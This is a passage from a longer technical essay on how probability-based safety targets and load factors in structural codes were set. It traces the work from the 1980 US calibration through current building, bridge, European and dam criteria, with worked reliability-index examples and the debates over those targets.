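While this work was under way, investigations of a series of disasters revealed several deficiencies in the codes' safety provisions and a need for better design against natural hazards, according to Ellingwood's account for NIST. Staff at the US National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, helped investigate the damage from Hurricane Camille on the Gulf Coast in 1969, the San Fernando earthquake in California in 1971, the Managua earthquake in Nicaragua in 1972 and Cyclone Tracy in Australia in 1974. Other investigations followed the collapse of the Hartford Civic Arena's roof in Connecticut in January 1978, after a storm of snow and freezing rain, and an earthquake in Miyagi, Japan, later that year.

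Blockley doesn't blame any particular collapse on the use of a single factor. The new method predates most of these disasters, since the Soviet regulations were already 14 years old when Hurricane Camille struck. The disasters are better evidence that committees could no longer rely on trial and error, because the errors were killing people and the public expected more. Separate factors would not have prevented every such failure, because, as he stresses, limit-state calculations leave out human error and accidents such as fires and floods.

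The committees for steel, concrete and other materials were each working towards their own load factors, which would have caused problems because most buildings combine several materials. Ellingwood, Galambos, Cornell and James MacGregor therefore met at the Bureau in the summer of 1979 to develop a single set of load factors for all materials, which the Bureau published in 1980.

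## How the probability targets in structural codes were set

Before Ellingwood's team could choose common load factors, it had to find out how safe existing designs in each material were. It used the reliability index, β, as the common measure.

### Calculating β

As before, R is the strength of a member, Q is the load effect, such as the bending moment in a beam, and the member fails when R is less than Q. In his 1981 paper, Galambos calculated β from the ratio of the two:

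$$\beta=\frac{\ln(\bar R/\bar Q)}{\sqrt{V_R^2+V_Q^2}}$$

The bars mark averages, and V is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Failure occurs when R is less than Q, which makes ln(R/Q) negative. The top of the fraction is roughly the average of ln(R/Q), and the bottom is roughly its standard deviation as long as both Vs are below about 0.3. So β is still the number of standard deviations between average behaviour and failure, as in the earlier formula based on the difference between R and Q.

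If the logarithms of R and Q follow normal distributions, each β corresponds to one failure probability:

| β | Failure probability |
| --- | --- |
| 1.75 | 1 in 25 |
| 2.0 | 1 in 44 |
| 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 3.5 | 1 in 4,300 |
| 4.0 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 4.5 | 1 in 290,000 |

β depends on the choice of distribution. The two beams with a factor of safety of 2 had βs of 3.6 for dead load and 2.8 for live load when strengths and loads followed normal distributions. The ratio formula gives 4.2 and 2.5 for the same beams. Galambos calls the reliability "notional", meaning that it is for comparing designs. It reflects only the natural variation in loads and strengths, whereas he writes that actual failures result from errors and omissions.

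Extreme winds and snowfalls don't follow either distribution well, so the team used a more general method for its main calculations. Ellingwood, in *A Comparison of General Design and Load Requirements in Building Codes*, describes the idea. The analyst converts every uncertain quantity to a scale u on which it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then β is the shortest distance from the origin to any combination of values at which the member is on the point of failing:

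$$\beta=\min_{u}\lVert u\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(u)=0$$

Here g is the safety margin, for example R − Q. If R and Q are both lognormal, this method gives the ratio formula again.

### One beam under three sets of rules

Galambos demonstrates the ratio formula on a steel floor beam that runs over two 28-foot spans. The floor weighs 57.5 pounds per square foot, and the largest live load in 50 years averages 30 pounds per square foot. Together they cause an average load effect of 2.33 million pound-inches, with a V of 0.11.

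He gets the beam's average strength by multiplying its nominal strength by three ratios:

$$\bar R=R_n\times P\times M\times F$$

P is the ratio of a beam's strength in tests to its strength in theory, M is the ratio of the steel's actual yield stress to the specified one, and F is the ratio of the beam's actual dimensions to the handbook's. P averages 1.06 in 41 tests of similar beams, M averages 1.05 and F averages 1.00. Galambos admits that choosing these values took some judgement. The combined V of the three ratios is 0.13.

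Under the 1978 allowable-stress rules, the designer needs a beam that weighs 62 pounds per foot. Galambos puts its average strength at 6.07 million pound-inches, so

$$\beta=\frac{\ln(6.07/2.33)}{\sqrt{0.13^2+0.11^2}}\approx 5.6$$

The plastic-design rules of the same year and the proposed new rules both allow a beam of 50 pounds per foot, with a β of 3.5. The allowable-stress beam is so much stronger because the allowable-stress rules base the limit on the most heavily stressed point, over the middle support. Plastic design takes into account that the beam can't collapse until it has also yielded elsewhere.

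This example contains an error. The three ratios multiply to 1.11, which is also the value in Galambos's own table of strengths for this type of beam, but he calculates with 1.17. With 1.11, the βs are about 5.3, 3.2 and 3.2. The comparison between the rules still holds, but correcting this 5% error in the average strength triples the calculated failure probability of the lighter beam, from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 1,600.

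### The calibration of 1979 and 1980

In calibration, engineers repeat this exercise for many members, pick a target from the results, and then derive the factors from that target. The National Bureau of Standards (1980) published the full account for A58, the American standard for the loads that buildings must carry, as *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion*.

The team first gathered statistics from published research. The largest wind load in 50 years averaged 78% of the value in the standard, with a V of 0.37, and the largest snow load averaged 82%, with a V of 0.26. For earthquakes, V was above 1. Ordinary reinforced-concrete beams were on average 5% to 14% stronger in bending than the codes assumed, while brick walls built under inspection were five to six times stronger.

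Next, the team calculated β for members that just met the rules of 1979. These are some of the results:

| Member | Main loads | β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steel beams | Dead and live | 2.5 |
| Concrete beams, bending | Dead and live | 2.8 |
| Concrete beams, shear, minimum reinforcement | Dead and live | 2.0 |
| Steel columns | Dead and live | 2.8 to 3.1 |
| Concrete columns | Dead and live | 3.1 to 3.4 |
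| Glued-laminated timber beams | Dead and live | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Brick wall, inspected | Dead and live | 7.4 |
| Same wall, uninspected | Dead and live | 4.7 |
| Steel beams | Mostly wind | About 2 |
| Steel beams, Boston | Earthquake | 2.0 |
| Steel beams, Los Angeles | Earthquake | 1.5 |

Taken literally, a β of 7.4 means that fewer than one wall in 10 trillion would fail. That figure is a by-product of rules that greatly underestimated the strength of brickwork, and nobody could have chosen it on purpose.

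Most of the common members in bending or compression fell between 2.5 and 3.0. The team set its targets at 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 when wind was included and 1.75 for earthquakes. Engineers generally agreed that existing designs were satisfactory, and the team thought codes should change cautiously. It therefore wanted new designs to be about as safe overall as old ones, but more consistent with one another.

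The lower targets for wind and earthquakes are harder to defend. In the simple conversion, a β of 1.75 allows about thirty times the failure probability of a β of 3.0. The Bureau's team thought the gap might be partly an artefact of the calculation, which ignored, for example, the wind load carried by cladding and neighbouring members. The team didn't settle the question. It told the profession to choose between showing that wind and earthquake calculations were conservative, showing that the safety level for ordinary loads was higher than necessary, explaining why lower safety was appropriate, and raising the factors. Until the profession chose, the team would copy existing practice.

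It did the same for wind that lifts a structure against its own weight. With a target of 2.0, the best wind factor was about 1.25, which the team rounded to 1.3 to match its other wind checks. A target of 2.5 would have needed a factor of 1.5, more than existing practice required.

### Solving for the factors

With the targets fixed, the team looked for load factors γ and a resistance factor φ for a check of the form

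$$\gamma_D D_n+\gamma_L L_n\;\le\;\phi R_n$$

where $D_n$, $L_n$ and $R_n$ are the nominal dead load, live load and strength. No single set of factors can give every member a β of exactly 3.0, because the uncertainty in the total load depends on how much of it is live load. The team therefore considered a range of typical cases. For each case i, it found the strength $R_i^{*}$ that would meet the target exactly and the strength $R_i$ that a given set of factors would require. It then chose the factors that made this sum smallest:

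$$\sum_i p_i\,(R_i^{*}-R_i)^2$$

The weight $p_i$ reflects how common each case is. For steel members under dead and live load, the team gave the largest weight, 35%, to a live load twice the dead load. For concrete, it gave 45% to a live load half the dead load. These weights were the team's best estimates, based on little survey data. Because the difference is squared, a member that is too weak counts as much as one that is too strong by the same amount. The team knew that it could penalise weakness more heavily, or add up lifetime costs instead, but preferred a simple rule for a first attempt.

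The best dead-load factor was about 1.10. The team doubted that engineers would accept such a low number and used 1.2. It then calculated the best values for the other factors:

| Member and main variable load | Best φ | Best live or snow factor | Best φ if that factor is 1.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steel beam, live | 0.96 | 2.10 | 0.78 |
| Steel beam, snow | 1.05 | 2.32 | 0.79 |
| Concrete beam, live | 0.87 | 1.83 | 0.81 |
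| Concrete beam, snow | 0.93 | 1.93 | 0.84 |

The concrete figures are for beams with the stronger of two common grades of reinforcement. The team wanted one factor for both live load and snow, and resistance factors of roughly 0.80 to 0.85 for beams. Either 1.6 or 1.7 would have done, and it chose 1.6 to leave the committees for each material a little more room. The result was

$$1.2D_n+1.6L_n\;\le\;\phi R_n$$

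The lower φ makes up for using a live load factor of 1.6 instead of 2.10, the best value for steel. If the live load is twice the dead load, the best factors require the beam's nominal strength to be (1.2 + 2 × 2.10)/0.96, or 5.63 times the dead load. With 1.6 and 0.78, it must be 5.64 times the dead load. The two rules differ more when the live load is small.

Each materials committee could still choose its own φ, and therefore its own β. The draft steel rules used a φ of 0.85 for beams, which gave a β of 2.8 for a typical floor and 2.9 for a typical snow-covered roof, according to the Bureau's calculations. With wind and live load, β ranged from 2.5 to 3.0 in the cases the team listed. Under the old rules, β for the team's representative steel beams had ranged from 2.1 to 3.1. For bolts and welds, Galambos reports a β of about 4.0, in line with the traditional practice of making connections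 stronger than the members they join.

### Where a target can come from

Ellingwood's account for NIST lists three sources for a target probability: designs that have proved acceptable in the past, professional consensus, and imposition by a legislature or regulator. The 1980 targets came mainly from past designs, which critics have attacked as copying. Consensus mattered too. The dead-load factor of 1.2 was a guess at what the profession would accept, and the A58 committee had to approve the whole scheme by ballot, after public review, before it entered the 1982 edition of the standard. American building codes later made the factors official by referring to the standard, but the engineers had already chosen the targets.

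Ellingwood's list leaves out the method from the discussion of expected harm, which is to minimise the cost of construction plus the expected cost of failure. Vrouwenvelder (2023), in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*, gives a version for structures. Suppose a design parameter X, such as the size of a beam, costs C₁ per unit, and the annual failure probability falls as exp(−X/a), where a is a constant. If a failure costs $C_f$ and the structure stands for n years, the total cost is

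$$C=C_0+C_1X+n\,C_f\,e^{-X/a}$$

and it is smallest when the annual failure probability is

$$P_f=\frac{aC_1}{nC_f}$$

This is the earlier result p = c/H, with c = aC₁ and H = nC_f.

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international group, bases its recommendations on this kind of optimisation, according to JCSS's *Target Reliability*. Vrouwenvelder reproduces its values, which apply to one year:

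| Relative cost of making the structure safer | Minor consequences | Moderate | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Normal | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Small | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

When failure would have large consequences, the table's target failure probability is about 80 times higher if safety is expensive (reliability index 3.7) than if it is cheap (4.7). For all such targets, JCSS assumes that quality management during design and construction has dealt with gross errors.

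Some targets are based instead on the risk to an individual. Vrouwenvelder describes a limit on a person's annual chance of dying in a structural failure, equal to 1 in 100,000 multiplied by a factor that depends on the cost of safety and how voluntary the risk is. To turn that into a limit on the probability of failure, an engineer also needs the chance that a failure would kill the person, which Vrouwenvelder says is difficult to estimate.

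### How the criteria fit together

A structural code uses several of the criteria from the start of this discussion at once:

| Part of the code | Example | Type of criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Failure probability of 1 in 740 over 50 years | Chance constraint |
| Nominal loads | Snow load with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any year | Quantile |
| Nominal strengths | Concrete strength that less than 10% of the concrete falls below | Quantile |
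| Design check | 1.2D + 1.6L is at most φR | Fixed inequality |

Committees and researchers deal with the probabilities, and the designer only checks the inequality. For Galambos's beam under the new rules, the designer checks that 85% of the nominal strength is at least the factored load effect. The beam passes, because the two values are 3.09 million and 3.02 million pound-inches. The full standard has several such inequalities for different combinations of loads, and the design must pass all of them, so the designer works to a worst-case target over a short, stated list. An operator could similarly enforce a probability target for an agent through a fixed payment cap.

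Snow has a 2% chance of exceeding the nominal load in this table in any year, and so a 64% chance of exceeding it at least once in 50 years. The load factor supplies much of the margin needed to meet the target failure probability. According to the National Academies Press' *Risk-Informed Approaches to Safety Regulation*, 1.6 times the 50-year wind load is about the same as the load from a 700-year wind. The chance of exceeding that load in 50 years is still about 7%, far more than the target, so the margin in the beam's strength has to cover the difference.

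The division between the levels is partly arbitrary, because a committee can arrive at the same beam by specifying a moderate load and a large factor or an extreme load and no factor. *Reliability Requirements*, a technical note on reliability-based design, gives the general rule that engineers should choose an improbably high design load and an improbably low design strength, so that a member that just passes the check has the required reliability.

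Not all nominal values are quantiles. Ellingwood notes that some live loads have not changed since the beginning of the 20th century, before anyone had surveyed what buildings hold. Live loads in the American, Canadian and European codes are close to the average or median of the 50-year maximum. Mexico City's code reportedly uses values between the 90% and 99.9% quantiles. Its floors aren't necessarily safer, because safety also depends on the load factors.

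American engineers recently began adjusting the snow load itself, instead of the load factor, to meet the probability target. STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* explains that the 1980 factor of 1.6 reflected average snow conditions at eight locations, so it required too much strength in some regions and too little in others. For the 2022 edition of the load standard, now called ASCE 7-22, researchers calculated the snow load separately for each site to meet the target. *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (2026) describes the procedure, in which the analyst simulates loads and strengths for a typical roof, counts the failures and increases the strength until the failures drop below the target number. Building Design+Construction's *Snow load design changes in ASCE/SEI 7-22* (2025) reports that the new snow load maps also differ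 by the building's risk category.

### Current targets for buildings

In 1980 the team said it had chosen its targets only so that it could select load factors intelligently. The commentary to the 2010 edition, ASCE 7-10, contained a table of acceptable reliability levels, and by 2022 the target was in the standard's first chapter.

The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2010) printed the table from the 2010 edition. The table sorts failures by type and buildings by risk category. Category II covers ordinary buildings, category III covers buildings whose failure would endanger many people, and category IV covers essential facilities such as hospitals.

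| Type of failure | Category II | Category III | Category IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual, and damage stays local | 3.0 | 3.25 | 3.5 |
| Sudden, or damage spreads widely | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4.0 |
| Sudden, and damage spreads widely | 4.0 | 4.25 | 4.5 |

STRUCTURE magazine confirms that ASCE 7-22 still has a target reliability index of 3.0 for gradual failures in category II. A building that bends visibly before it breaks gives people time to leave, so the standard allows a higher probability of this kind of failure. Raising the index from 3.0 to 4.0 cuts the failure probability by a factor of about 43. By the reasoning behind p = c/H, that reduction would be right if a sudden, spreading failure did about 43 times as much harm as a gradual, local one and cost the same to prevent.

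The table also pairs each β with an annual failure probability, which is confusing because the βs are for 50 years. For β = 3.0 the annual probability is 3 in 100,000. Multiplied by 50, that is 0.15%, close to the 0.13% that corresponds to a β of 3.0. (AISC's version has 5 in 100,000 beside some of the 3.5s. That must be a misprint for 5 in a million, the figure that appears beside another 3.5 in the same table.)

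Earthquake targets differ from the others in assuming that the earthquake has already happened. Under the most severe shaking that the standard considers, the chance of partial or total collapse should be at most 10% for categories I and II, 6% for category III and 3% for category IV. To get an annual probability of collapse, an engineer would have to combine these figures with the chances of earthquakes of every strength at the site.

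The European code EN 1990 sorts structures into three consequence classes and gives each a β for two reference periods. Vrouwenvelder lists them from the edition of the early 2000s:

| Consequence class | β for 1 year | β for 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CC1, lowest consequences | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| CC2, middle class | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| CC3, highest consequences | 5.2 | 4.3 |

The two columns describe roughly the same level of safety. A β of 4.7 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1.3 in a million a year. Over 50 independent years that adds up to 65 in a million, or a β of 3.8.

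Failures in different years aren't independent, though, because a beam that is weak this year will also be weak next year. Ellingwood reports that existing designs in North America and western Europe tend to have a β of 2.5 to 3.0 over 50 years, or 3.2 to 4.0 over one year. At the lower ends of those ranges, the 50-year failure probability is only about nine times the annual one.

### Current targets for bridges

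American bridge designers have aimed for a β of 3.5 since 1994. Dennis Mertz explains the choice in his ASPIRE column *AASHTO LRFD* (2008). The code's developers analysed a sample of bridges built to the previous rules, found an average failure probability of about 2 in 10,000 for each member, and made that average the target. Some short bridges in service had a β of only 1.5, or a failure probability of about 6 in 100, yet engineers didn't consider them unsafe.

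In *Target Reliability for New, Existing and Historical Structures*, Nowak and Kaszyńska suggest that if a class of structures has had no reported problems, the lowest β in the class can serve as the target. For American bridges, this would have set a much weaker standard than the average did.

Their calculations also show that the new code made the reliability of bridges much more uniform. For steel girders in bending, β ranged from 2.00 to 3.96 under the old rules, depending on span and girder spacing. Under the 2010 edition of the new code, it ranged only from 4.19 to 4.32, well above the stated target of 3.5.

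Targets for existing bridges are lower. Mertz writes that engineers can use a β of 2.5 when they rate how much load an existing bridge may carry. Nowak and Kaszyńska justify lower targets for existing structures on the grounds that adding strength to a finished bridge costs much more than designing it in. They would also let secondary members fail about ten times as often as main ones, on the assumption that the consequences are a tenth as large. Both arguments follow the logic of expected harm, although the main target came from past practice.

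### Comparing the numbers

The targets below have different reference periods, so the last column divides each failure probability by the number of years in its period. All the targets apply to individual members, and the European figure also applies to whole structures.

| Structure | β | Reference period | Failure probability over the period | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary US building, gradual failure | 3.0 | 50 years | 1 in 740 | 1 in 37,000 |
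| US bridge girder | 3.5 | 75 years | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 320,000 |
| Offshore platform | 2.0 to 2.8 | 20 years | 1 in 44 to 1 in 390 | 1 in 880 to 1 in 7,800 |
| European structure, class CC2 | 3.8 | 50 years | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 690,000 |

The periods for American buildings, bridges and offshore platforms come from the National Academies Press, which describes the platform figures as the result of calibrating new rules to an older code. It also estimates that a well-designed frame, in which other members can take over from one that fails, is only about a tenth as likely to fail in a given year as a single member. Mertz makes the same point about bridges, where the deck can pass load from a weakening girder to its neighbours.

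The European target for a class CC2 structure is almost 19 times as strict as the American one for an ordinary building, but European buildings are not necessarily 19 times as safe. Ellingwood compared the βs that researchers had calculated for members designed to codes on both continents and found them broadly similar, even though the codes specified different loads, strengths and factors.

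## Objections to the structural targets, and the replies

A committee that takes its target from existing designs learns how safe those designs are, but not whether they were safe enough or used more steel than necessary. In Aspire (2008), Mertz conceded that the American bridge calibration copied a practice "based upon subjectively chosen factors of safety". Bridges had proved safe for 75 years, but he thought the question of how safe is safe enough was still open.

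The usual reply is that a long record shows what society accepts, since people would have demanded stronger bridges if too many had fallen. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023) recently made this argument in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*. They calculated β for 810 combinations of material, type of failure and load under the European codes, which let each country choose one of three formulas for combining loads. The weighted average β over 50 years was 3.74 under one formula and about 3.5 under the other two, against a target of 3.8. European countries have used all three formulas for roughly 20 years, and nobody has reported more failures as a result, so Köhler and his colleagues infer that people find the performance acceptable.

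But a β of 3.5 allows about two and a half times as many failures as 3.74. If the record looks equally good at both levels, a committee can't use it to choose between them. The record is also much better at revealing weak structures than wasteful ones, because people don't complain about beams that are too strong. The formula with the highest average β produced values from 2.4 to 4.5, or failure probabilities from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 290,000. Köhler and colleagues regard that spread as a waste of materials. They replaced the common factor of 1.5 for variable loads with 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for floor loads, and lowered the factor for permanent loads from 1.35 to 1.19. These changes reduced the standard deviation of β from 0.46 to 0.24.

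### Targets from costs and lives saved

A committee can avoid copying the past by working out what a failure costs. Rackwitz (2002), in *Risk acceptability and optimization*, extends the idea behind p = c/H to a structure that its owner rebuilds after every failure. Let C be the construction cost, H the other losses in a failure, ν the failure rate per year and γ the interest rate after inflation. The best design minimises

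$$C+(C+H)\,\frac{\nu}{\gamma}$$

The fraction ν/γ is the expected number of future failures, with later ones counting for less. If each failure costs £20 million in rebuilding and other losses, the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 a year and the interest rate is 2%, the expected cost of future failures is £10,000 in today's money. At 5% it is only £4,000, so a higher interest rate justifies a weaker structure. Rackwitz argues that public decisions should use a rate of about 2%, in line with long-run economic growth.

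Putting deaths into H is harder. Rackwitz uses the life quality index, which combines income and life expectancy:

$$L=\frac{g^{\,q}\,e}{q}$$

Here g is the yearly income per person that is available for reducing risk, and e is life expectancy. The exponent q is the time people spend on paid work divided by the time they don't, and averages about 0.19. The reasoning is that people choose how much to work, and so reveal how they value money against free time. A safety measure is acceptable if it doesn't lower L, which means that

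$$\frac{dg}{g}+\frac{1}{q}\,\frac{de}{e}\;\ge\;0$$

With q at 0.19, a 1% gain in life expectancy justifies giving up about 5% of g each year. For a country with a g of $14,500 and a life expectancy of 77, Rackwitz puts the cost of averting a death at about $500,000 and includes that amount in H for each expected death. He also derives a minimum standard from the index. With the same data, it requires society to keep paying for safety until averting one more expected death would cost more than about $1.9 million.

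He concludes that the cheapest design over a structure's lifetime is almost always safer than this minimum. On his figures, that is true if rebuilding and material losses exceed about $1.4 million per expected death. A cheap structure that holds a crowd, such as a temporary grandstand, could fall short. In *Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design*, Fischer, Barnardo-Viljoen and colleagues (2019) warn that the targets of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety come from minimising monetary cost and so don't guarantee acceptable safety for people. Their method adds a minimum reliability based on the cost of saving lives and underlies the targets in ISO 2394, the international standard on structural reliability (ISO, 2015).

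The calculations of the cheapest β and the minimum β for life safety have almost the same form. In Köhler (2025), *Target Reliability II*, the cheapest β depends on the cost of a failure relative to the cost of extra safety. The minimum β for life safety depends on the expected deaths, multiplied by what society will pay to prevent one death, relative to the same cost of extra safety. *Determining Target Reliability Index of Structures Based on Cost Optimization* sets the target at whichever β is larger.

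Cost may also explain why earthquake targets should be lower than others, a question the American calibration left open in 1980. JCSS recommends a lower reliability class when the standard deviation of a load or strength is more than 40% of its mean, because high reliability then becomes prohibitively expensive. The American team had put the standard deviation of earthquake loads at more than 100% of the mean.

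Someone using the cost method still has to choose a price for a life, and the estimates Rackwitz cites run from under $1 million to over $10 million. If deaths dominate the losses, the target failure rate varies tenfold across that range. He considers the high values inefficient, since the extra money could save more lives elsewhere. JCSS accepts that the best level of reliability becomes more controversial when lives are at stake.

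### Mistakes and the shape of the tail

The cost method also treats the notional failure probability as the real one, but the calculation leaves out mistakes, and most failures begin with one. Love and colleagues (2011) cite a 1976 survey by Matousek and Schneider in which gross errors caused 80% to 90% of failures in buildings, bridges and other structures. A British committee on temporary supports, chaired by Stephen Bragg, reported in the 1970s that hardly any of the failures it studied involved a problem beyond the technology of the time. In one set of Irish cases, contractors made about 60% of the errors and designers 40%, but designers were responsible for the three failures that could have been the most serious.

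If errors cause 80% to 90% of failures and the calculation is right about the rest, the true failure rate is five to ten times the calculated one. Cutting the calculated probability tenfold would then prevent only 9% to 18% of all failures, though somewhat more in practice because a stronger beam also survives some mistakes. Spending money on checking drawings and inspecting sites may therefore save more lives than raising β.

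Even without mistakes, the result depends on the tails of the distributions, where there is little data. Ghosn, Frangopol and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability-Based Performance Indicators for Structural Members*, explain that full-scale tests are expensive, scale models may behave differently from real members, and extreme loads are rare. Engineers therefore choose a distribution partly by physical reasoning. For instance, the sum of many small effects should be roughly normal, and the product of many effects should be lognormal.

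The choice matters a great deal. Suppose a floor's largest load in 50 years has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25:

| Distribution of the load | Chance of exceeding 1.25 | Chance of exceeding 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 16% | 1 in 32,000 |
| Lognormal | 15% | 1 in 600 |
| Gumbel, often used for maximum loads | 14% | 1 in 300 |

A survey of a few dozen floors couldn't distinguish these distributions, yet they differ a hundredfold in the tail.

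Defenders reply that the probabilities are only for comparing designs, and that many errors cancel in a comparison. To see why, suppose a committee's figure for average strength is wrong by a factor b. Let r be the true ratio of average strength to average load in an old beam, and V the combined uncertainty. The committee calculates

$$\beta=\frac{\ln(b\,r)}{V}$$

Calibration makes this β the target and solves for the ratio a new beam of the same kind needs, which is r whatever the values of b and V. The 5% error in Galambos's beam example would have cancelled too if he had made it in both halves of a calibration. Ghosn and colleagues similarly report that calibrating to past performance makes standards robust to poor data.

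This is a good defence of calibration, but the errors don't cancel if they differ between steel and timber, or if a committee borrows a target from someone else's calculation. The defence also conflicts with the case for cost-based targets, because a notional probability is good enough for checking that a new beam matches an old one, but multiplying it by the cost of a collapse gives only a notional expected cost.

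### The dispute over public safety

Frank Heger, a consulting engineer, objected early on to the statistics behind the American load factors because some of the studies left out important uncertainties in dead and snow loads (Heger 1980). In *Public Safety* (1993), he compared the 1986 steel rules, which used load and resistance factors, with the older allowable-stress rules. He found a significant loss of reliability for typical beams, although the official commentary said that the reliability index hadn't fallen. He also thought, from investigating failures and reviewing other engineers' designs, that real dead loads varied too much for a factor of 1.2. He wanted practising engineers from the main professional bodies to revise the factors together, and suggested interim values that would restore the old level of safety.

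Rosowsky, Hassan and Kumar (1994) reviewed the calibration independently in *Calibration of Current Factors in LRFD for Steel*. They found that the old rules had been inconsistent across combinations of loads, whereas the new factors for steel beams assumed a fairly uniform β of about 2.6. They agreed that engineers might need better ways to estimate dead load, but thought that arbitrarily increasing the factor could make designs too conservative. Marek (1995), in a discussion, stressed that such standards depend on extensive research and experience. The argument continued until at least 1996, when the same journal published another *Discussion*.

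βs can be uniform and still be lower than before, so the uniformity that Rosowsky and his co-authors found doesn't rebut Heger's main claim. Later calculations partly support him. In *Reliability of the Member Stability Criteria in the 2005 AISC Specification*, Galambos (2006) repeated the analysis with newer data, including 20,295 measurements of steel's yield stress. He found βs above about 2.5 for beams in the usual range, so the new data hardly changed the results from 1986. But when the live load was less than twice the dead load, a design with a single factor of safety had a higher β than one with separate factors.

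The 1980 team's calculations had favoured a dead load factor of 1.10, while Heger thought even 1.2 was too low. They probably differed because the team's statistics describe buildings whose designers added up the weight correctly, while someone who investigates failures also sees buildings whose designers left out part of it, such as the roofing. A larger factor would cover some of those mistakes, but it would also require extra material in every building without them.

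The same cost came up in an exchange about bridges in STRUCTURE magazine's *Operational, Redundancy, and Ductility Factors for Bridge Structures* (2020). An article had argued that a bridge carrying 200,000 to 300,000 vehicles a day shouldn't be less safe than a two-storey building with 30 to 40 occupants. A commenter answered that every overdesigned major bridge means another bridge isn't built, or perhaps a dozen old ones aren't strengthened. The reply was that such trade-offs are a matter for government budgets, not technical discussion. That is hard to accept, because setting a design factor already commits part of the budget.

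### Failures of different severity

A chance constraint treats a beam that is slightly overloaded in the same way as one that is hopelessly overloaded. Broccardo and Royset (2026), in *Beyond the Design Point*, propose a reliability index that distinguishes them. Let Y be the safety margin, strength minus load, so that failure means Y ≤ 0. They start with the failures and add the nearest near-failures, in order, until the average margin of the whole group is zero. The share of all cases in that group is the buffered failure probability:

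$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid Y\le y^*\,]=0,\qquad p_{\text{buf}}=P(Y\le y^*),\qquad \beta_{\text{buf}}=-\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{buf}})$$

The last step converts the probability to an index in the usual way, where Φ is the normal distribution function. It takes more near-failures to balance deeper failures, so the buffered probability rises and the index falls.

Suppose two designs each fail in 10 of 10,000 equally likely cases. The first fails by a margin of 1 each time and the second by 10. For both, the next-worst cases are safe by a margin of 1. Adding 10 of these safe cases to the first design's failures brings the average margin to zero, which makes a group of 20. The second design's failures require 100 safe cases, which makes a group of 110. The ordinary β is 3.1 for both designs, but the buffered index, which is calculated from the group's size, is 2.9 for the first and 2.3 for the second.

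The buffered probability is CVaR in another form. If the loss is load minus strength, it is the fraction of cases, counted from the worst, whose CVaR is exactly zero. Requiring it to be at most q is therefore the same as requiring the CVaR of the worst fraction q to be at most zero. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) confirms that the two are equivalent as constraints, though minimising one may produce a different structure from minimising the other. The paper suggests that engineers may find the buffered version more natural because they already work with failure probabilities.

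Using the buffered probability may bring little practical gain for ordinary structures. Broccardo and Royset compare two loads on the same member, one with a heavier tail, both set to give a failure probability of 2.45 in 10,000 (β = 3.486). The buffered probabilities are about 7.0 and 6.7 in 10,000 (buffered indices of 3.194 and 3.208), a difference of only 5%. If the tail of the margin falls off exponentially, the buffered probability is always e (about 2.7) times the ordinary one and adds no information. It becomes useful when some failures are much more severe than others, as in the example with margins of 1 and 10.

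The margin also doesn't measure how much harm a failure would do. A beam overloaded by 10% may crack above an empty room or fall on a crowd. The American building targets partly account for this by requiring a higher β where a failure would be sudden or would spread.

### Members and whole structures

Most targets apply to a single beam, column or connection, but people die when a floor or a building collapses. According to Ghosn and colleagues, many codes state the reliability index β instead of a failure probability partly because readers might take "failure" to mean collapse, even though the failure of one member often doesn't cause one.

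How the members depend on one another can matter more than the target itself. With a β of 3.0, each member has a 1 in 740 chance of failing in 50 years. Suppose a structure has 100 such members:

| Arrangement | Chance of collapse |
| --- | --- |
| Any one failure causes collapse, and failures are independent | 12.6% |
| Any one failure causes collapse, and all members fail together or not at all | 1 in 740 |
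| Collapse needs two particular members to fail, independently | 1 in 550,000 |

Real structures lie in between, because the same storm loads every member and a failing member shifts load onto its neighbours. Each member would need a β of 4.2 to bring the first arrangement's failure probability down to 1 in 740.

JCSS meets the objection by applying its targets to the whole structure or, as an approximation, to the member or type of failure that dominates the risk. It asks for higher reliability where several types of failure matter equally. American earthquake rules also set their limits on collapse of the structure. For most other loads, the member target works only if the designer separately makes sure that one failure won't spread.

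### Dams and the probable maximum flood

Dam engineers long preferred a worst-case target. An earth dam that overflows can wash away and release its whole reservoir, so where a town lay downstream, they sized the spillway for the probable maximum flood. This is the largest flood that experts consider reasonably possible at the site, and it has no stated probability. They chose this target partly because a failure would be so destructive and partly because a century of river records is too short for estimating the size of a flood with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year.

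The maximum flood is still an estimate, and engineers have raised it at many sites after recording larger storms. Existing dams that had met the old figure then fell short of the new one, and enlarging all their spillways would have been very expensive. Dams also fail for reasons other than floods. Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976 because water eroded it from within while its reservoir was first being filled.

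Starting in the 1990s, agencies in Australia and the United States added risk-based guidelines to direct limited money to the dams and defects where it would do the most good. The US Bureau of Reclamation looks for ways to reduce the risk if a dam's failure probability is above 1 in 10,000 a year or its expected loss of life is above 0.001 deaths a year. The first guideline resembles a chance constraint and the second a mean target. For a dam whose failure would kill 100 people, the second guideline is ten times as strict. Many regulators still require new dams above populated areas to withstand the probable maximum flood.

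### Ronan Point and the loss of one wall

Ronan Point was a 22-storey block of flats in east London, built from large concrete panels. In May 1968 a gas explosion on the 18th floor blew out a load-bearing wall. At one corner of the building, the floors above lost their support and fell, and their weight brought down all the floors below. Four people died.

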